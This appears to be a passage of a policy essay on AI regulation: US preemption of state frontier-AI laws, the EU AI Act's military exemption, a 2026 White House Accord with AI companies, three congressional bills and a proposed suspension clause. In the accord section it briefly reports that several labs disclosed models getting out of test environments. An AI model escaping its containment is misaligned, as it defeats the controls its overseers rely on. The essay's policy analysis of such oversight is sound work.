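In March 2026 the White House went back to Congress with a National Policy Framework, a set of nonbinding recommendations. It asked Congress to override any state law that creates "undue burdens" or gets in the way of "global AI dominance", as quoted in Reed Smith's *Decoding the 2026 White House AI blueprint*. The framework also warned against open-ended liability, according to Crossan, Franco and Serafino's *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Two days earlier, Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn had released a draft bill that differed notably from the framework on copyright and developers' liability, according to the law firm blog Alston Privacy.

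The Federal Trade Commission tried another approach in July, when it asked for comments on a proposed policy statement. The order had told the commission to explain when a state law that makes a model alter truthful answers would conflict with the federal ban on deceptive business practices. The proposed statement says that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. A judge would have to settle the question, and a policy statement would not bind the judge.

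### From a ceiling to a floor

Meanwhile, the proposals in Congress became narrower. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have preempted state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). Unlike most preemption proposals, it had an end date. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

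The two members' FRONTIER Act followed in July. Obernolte said it would keep the United States "the global leader in AI" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The July text would have stopped states from placing new obligations on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. It left in place general law, state rules for companies that use AI, and protections for children.

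Trahan's revision of 19 November would let states set stricter rules than the federal law, an arrangement known as floor preemption. Suppose federal law required developers to report a serious incident within ten days, while one state allowed fifteen days and another only three. Under a floor, the three-day rule would stand, but the federal limit would replace the fifteen-day rule. Under a ceiling, the ten-day limit would apply in both states. A floor is harder to apply when neither law is stricter in every respect. If a state requires quick reports of a few kinds of accident and federal law requires slower reports of many kinds, someone has to decide which is more protective.

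By early December 2026, Congress had not preempted the state laws on advanced AI, and Democrats were about to take control of the House. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were still legislating despite Trump's order. The president and several agencies had acted on the argument about foreign rivals, but Congress, whose agreement mattered most, had not been persuaded.

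### The state laws that stand

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar. The New York dates and duties below come from *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article by the trade publication The Paypers. Those for Illinois come from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| Law | In force | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
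| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

The usual objection to state regulation, that companies would face fifty different sets of rules, is weaker against the California and New York statutes. Differing rules are a real problem for a small company that sells nationwide, but both states reserve their main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A developer that reports an incident within 72 hours will also normally meet both states' deadlines. The differences could still grow if other states adopted their own definitions or tests.

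California's law lets a developer redact the documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The state's attorney general could therefore investigate a doubtful redaction later, and the public has to rely on that office to do so because no one else can seek the law's civil penalties.

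The law also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. A developer's safety framework would not have to cover the military lawfully using its model in a cyberattack, but it would still have to cover a criminal using the model in the same way. The exclusion limits what the state can demand, but a defence contract alone does not exempt a developer from the law.

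### One model, a hospital and an army

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on the system's purpose, so it can cover private contractors as well as ministries. The article also leaves member states' powers over national security unchanged.

If a developer offers a general-purpose model to the European public and both a hospital and an army buy it, the EU AI Act would treat their uses differently.

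| Activity | Does the act apply? |
|---|---|
| The developer sells the model to the public | Yes. It must document the model, have a copyright policy and summarise the training data |
| The model is among the most capable | Yes. The developer must also assess serious risks, secure the model and report serious incidents |
| The hospital uses a tool built on the model to rank emergency patients | Yes. The tool counts as high-risk and needs human oversight |
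| The army uses the ordinary version to analyse intelligence | Not to the army's use. The developer keeps its duties for the public model |
| The developer builds a targeting system for the army alone | No |
| The police later use that targeting system to watch a border | Yes. They must make sure that it complies |

The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. A developer that sells a product to an army keeps its duties under the act if civilians also use that product, as the act's recitals (the explanatory notes at the start) confirm. But the developer can keep a military system outside the rules by building it as a separate version for the army. If engineers then found a dangerous flaw in the military version that the public model shared, they would have to address it in the public one. It is less clear whether they would have to report an accident that happened only during a military operation.

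Courts may reject some government claims that a use of AI concerns national security. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice held that a government cannot avoid EU law merely by citing national security. It found that privacy law still covered telephone and internet companies that had to keep customers' data for security services. The AI Act seems to leave less room for that reasoning, because its national security exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity" doing the work.

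The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened an AI convention for signature in September 2024. It binds governments rather than companies. Article 3 excludes national defence altogether. Governments also do not have to apply the convention to AI work that protects their national security interests, on the understanding that the work respects democratic institutions and international law, including human rights law.

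This security clause binds governments less than an ordinary duty would, but it does not exempt them completely. A person whom a security service misidentified using AI could not rely on the convention if the government had declined to apply it. In a Council of Europe country, that person could still take a privacy complaint to the European Court of Human Rights after trying the national courts. Someone in the United States could not, although the country has signed the AI convention.

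### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check those controls, and hire an outside auditor to assess them. An independent committee of the board should receive the results and make sure the company fixes any problems.

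Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though it says laws might eventually make sense. The signatories also promised to stop their models from breaking into computer systems, after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents in which models got out of test environments.

The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies accepted some in December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

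| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

A company could meet all of these dates without completing an audit, because the auditors have no deadline. The companies only "will aim" to hold the board meeting, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They choose their own auditors, who report to the board. A commercial auditor argued in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that the accord needs rules for auditors too, since careful auditors could otherwise lose work to careless ones. Auditors would profit from such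 rules, but the same risk is well known in financial auditing, where the client also pays the auditor.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force that oversees the accord. One of the vice chairs is Andrew Ferguson, who also leads the Federal Trade Commission, and this may give the accord's promises slightly more legal force than they seem to have. If a company falsely told customers that an outside auditor had approved its controls, the commission could treat the claim as deceptive. A company that missed a deadline and admitted it would be much harder to punish.

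In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on eight promises from 2023, using what the companies had disclosed. The average score was only about half the maximum. The companies scored lowest on protecting their models from theft, although some may have had good security without disclosing it. An outsider could not tell poor security from good security that was kept private, which is a problem with any pledge that lacks an independent check.

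Two weeks before the accord, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other advocacy groups had asked the Senate for more in a joint letter (ARI, 2026). They wanted mandatory standards, independent audits and a federal floor, and argued that these were necessary "with our national security" at stake. They too made a security claim, but used it as a reason to bind the companies.

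### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals to regulate advanced AI that Congress had by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would preempt stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Main difference |
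|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A developer needs approval before it can release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, liability for harm to third parties and possible limits on the pace of development |

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would turn the informal approvals of 2026 into a licensing system. Developers might prefer that to an unpublished framework because they could read the rule and challenge a refusal. But officials could also withhold a licence from a company that displeases them, so supporters of the control view would want the statute to list the permitted reasons for refusal.

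The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. A business whose systems an AI agent had damaged could then bring a claim against the developer without waiting for officials to act. The bill would also let the regulator require a developer to limit how quickly its models' abilities grow and to keep people involved in research that AI might otherwise do alone.

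The draft's main weakness is its timing. The commerce secretary could begin issuing emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months. Until then, the government would have its strongest power over developers while the public lacked most of the protections.

### Six tests for a suspension

The wartime record suggests six questions about any suspension: whether it has an end date, whether an official has a duty to end it, whether injured people keep their claims, whether a court can review the decision to suspend, whether anyone compensates the people who lose by it, and whether the public learns what happened.

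| Provision | End date | Official who must end it | Claims kept | Court review | Compensation | Public reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order against state AI laws | None | None | Yes, while state law stands | Yes | None | A list of the laws it targets |
| EU military exemption | None | None | Only under other laws | Possible | None in the act | None |
| Council of Europe security clause | None | None | Under human rights law | Possible | Possible under human rights law | None for exempt work |
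| California redactions | None | None | Yes, with records kept for five years | If the state sues | None | A reason for each redaction, where possible |
| White House Accord | None | None | Yes | None | None | None promised |

The provisions differ too much to compare with a simple score. The accord suspends no law, but it is in the table because supporters may offer it as a substitute for legislation. A permanent military exemption does not need an end date as an emergency measure does, since armies will always have some needs that civilian rules do not fit. But the European exemption lacks a periodic check on whether developers use it only for military work. A regulator could provide one by publishing the number of exempt systems each year without naming them.

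Court review is the strongest part of the December 2025 order, because the task force has to persuade a judge to strike down a state law. The funding conditions are more worrying, because a state that promises not to enforce a law leaves it on the books, and residents may think they are protected when they are not. Publishing each agreement and its end date would take little effort.

None of the measures in the table gives an official a duty to end it. The June draft from the House would not have needed such an official, because state laws would have automatically taken effect again after its three-year limit. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have kept claims under general law, so a negligence suit, for instance, could have continued even where a state could no longer require an audit.

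### The objection from speed

A government in a real emergency may have only hours to act. If a foreign intelligence service were about to steal a model, officials might have to move it to a military site before anyone could complete a safety report. A hearing would take too long, and a public notice could reveal the model's location to the thieves. Officials might also hesitate at a dangerous moment if they feared a later lawsuit.

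Most safeguards can apply after a suspension has begun, so they need not delay it. An official can sign an order in minutes, and it can take effect at once. The end date matters weeks later, the courts can review the decision afterwards, and an injured person can claim compensation later still. Roosevelt approved the plan to postpone antitrust cases on the day he received it, even though the plan required officials to study each case and publish their decisions.

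Officials still have to write reasons while they are busy, and a company may be reluctant to start a long project under an exemption that could lapse in two months. A government can reduce that reluctance by continuing to protect what the company did under the exemption after it ends, as Congress did with the wartime antitrust certificates. Public notice is the hardest safeguard to defend in every case, but officials could withhold the company's name and the technical details for a time and still disclose that they had suspended a particular duty.

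Whether an exception expires automatically also matters. Since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress has generally been unable to cancel an executive decision without passing a new law, which the president can veto. If an exception continued until Congress stopped it, opponents would therefore need two thirds of both houses to end it over a veto. If it expired automatically, the president would need a majority in both houses to extend it. Automatic expiry puts the burden on the people who want the exception, without delaying the original decision.

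### What a good clause would say

A suspension clause in a federal AI law could read roughly as follows:

1. The Secretary of Commerce may suspend a named duty for a named developer. The Secretary must first find in writing that compliance would cause a specific harm to national security, and that no milder measure would prevent it.
2. The suspension takes effect immediately and ends after 60 days. Only an act of Congress can extend it, for no more than one year at a time.
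3. The Secretary must end the suspension earlier if the harm has passed.
4. Within seven days, the Secretary must publish the duty suspended, the reason in general terms and the end date. Congress's intelligence and commerce committees receive the full finding.
5. The developer must keep all relevant records and carry out the suspended duty within 15 days of the end date. Time limits for lawsuits stop running in the meantime.
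6. Any affected person may ask a federal court to review the suspension. The judge may read secret evidence, and a lawyer with a security clearance may argue against the government.
7. A person whom the suspension injures may claim full compensation from the United States. The developer is not liable for obeying the suspension but remains liable for everything else.
8. No official may ask a developer to disregard a duty under this law except through this procedure.

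Suppose the law required public reports of serious incidents, and on 1 March a developer found that its model could break a common form of encryption. The Secretary could suspend publication on 2 March to give banks and hospitals time to replace the encryption. By 9 March the public would know that the Secretary had suspended one reporting duty for security reasons. The suspension would end on 1 May, and the developer would have to publish its report by 16 May. If criminals had meanwhile exploited the weakness to steal $2 million from a company that a prompt report would have warned, the company could seek that money from the government.

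The company would still have to prove that the missing report caused its loss. That is difficult when the relevant evidence is secret, as many inventors under secrecy orders discovered. The preserved records and the cleared lawyer in the clause are meant to help, but a judge would probably still give officials considerable latitude. Compensation would also give the Treasury a reason to ask whether a suspension was worth its cost, which the government can easily ignore when others bear the loss.

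Even with the yearly limit on extensions, Congress could still renew an exception for decades, as it did with the cap on nuclear liability. The final item would not stop a developer from doing a favour for officials who controlled its contracts or exports, but it would make the officials' request unlawful and give an employee who learned of it something definite to report.
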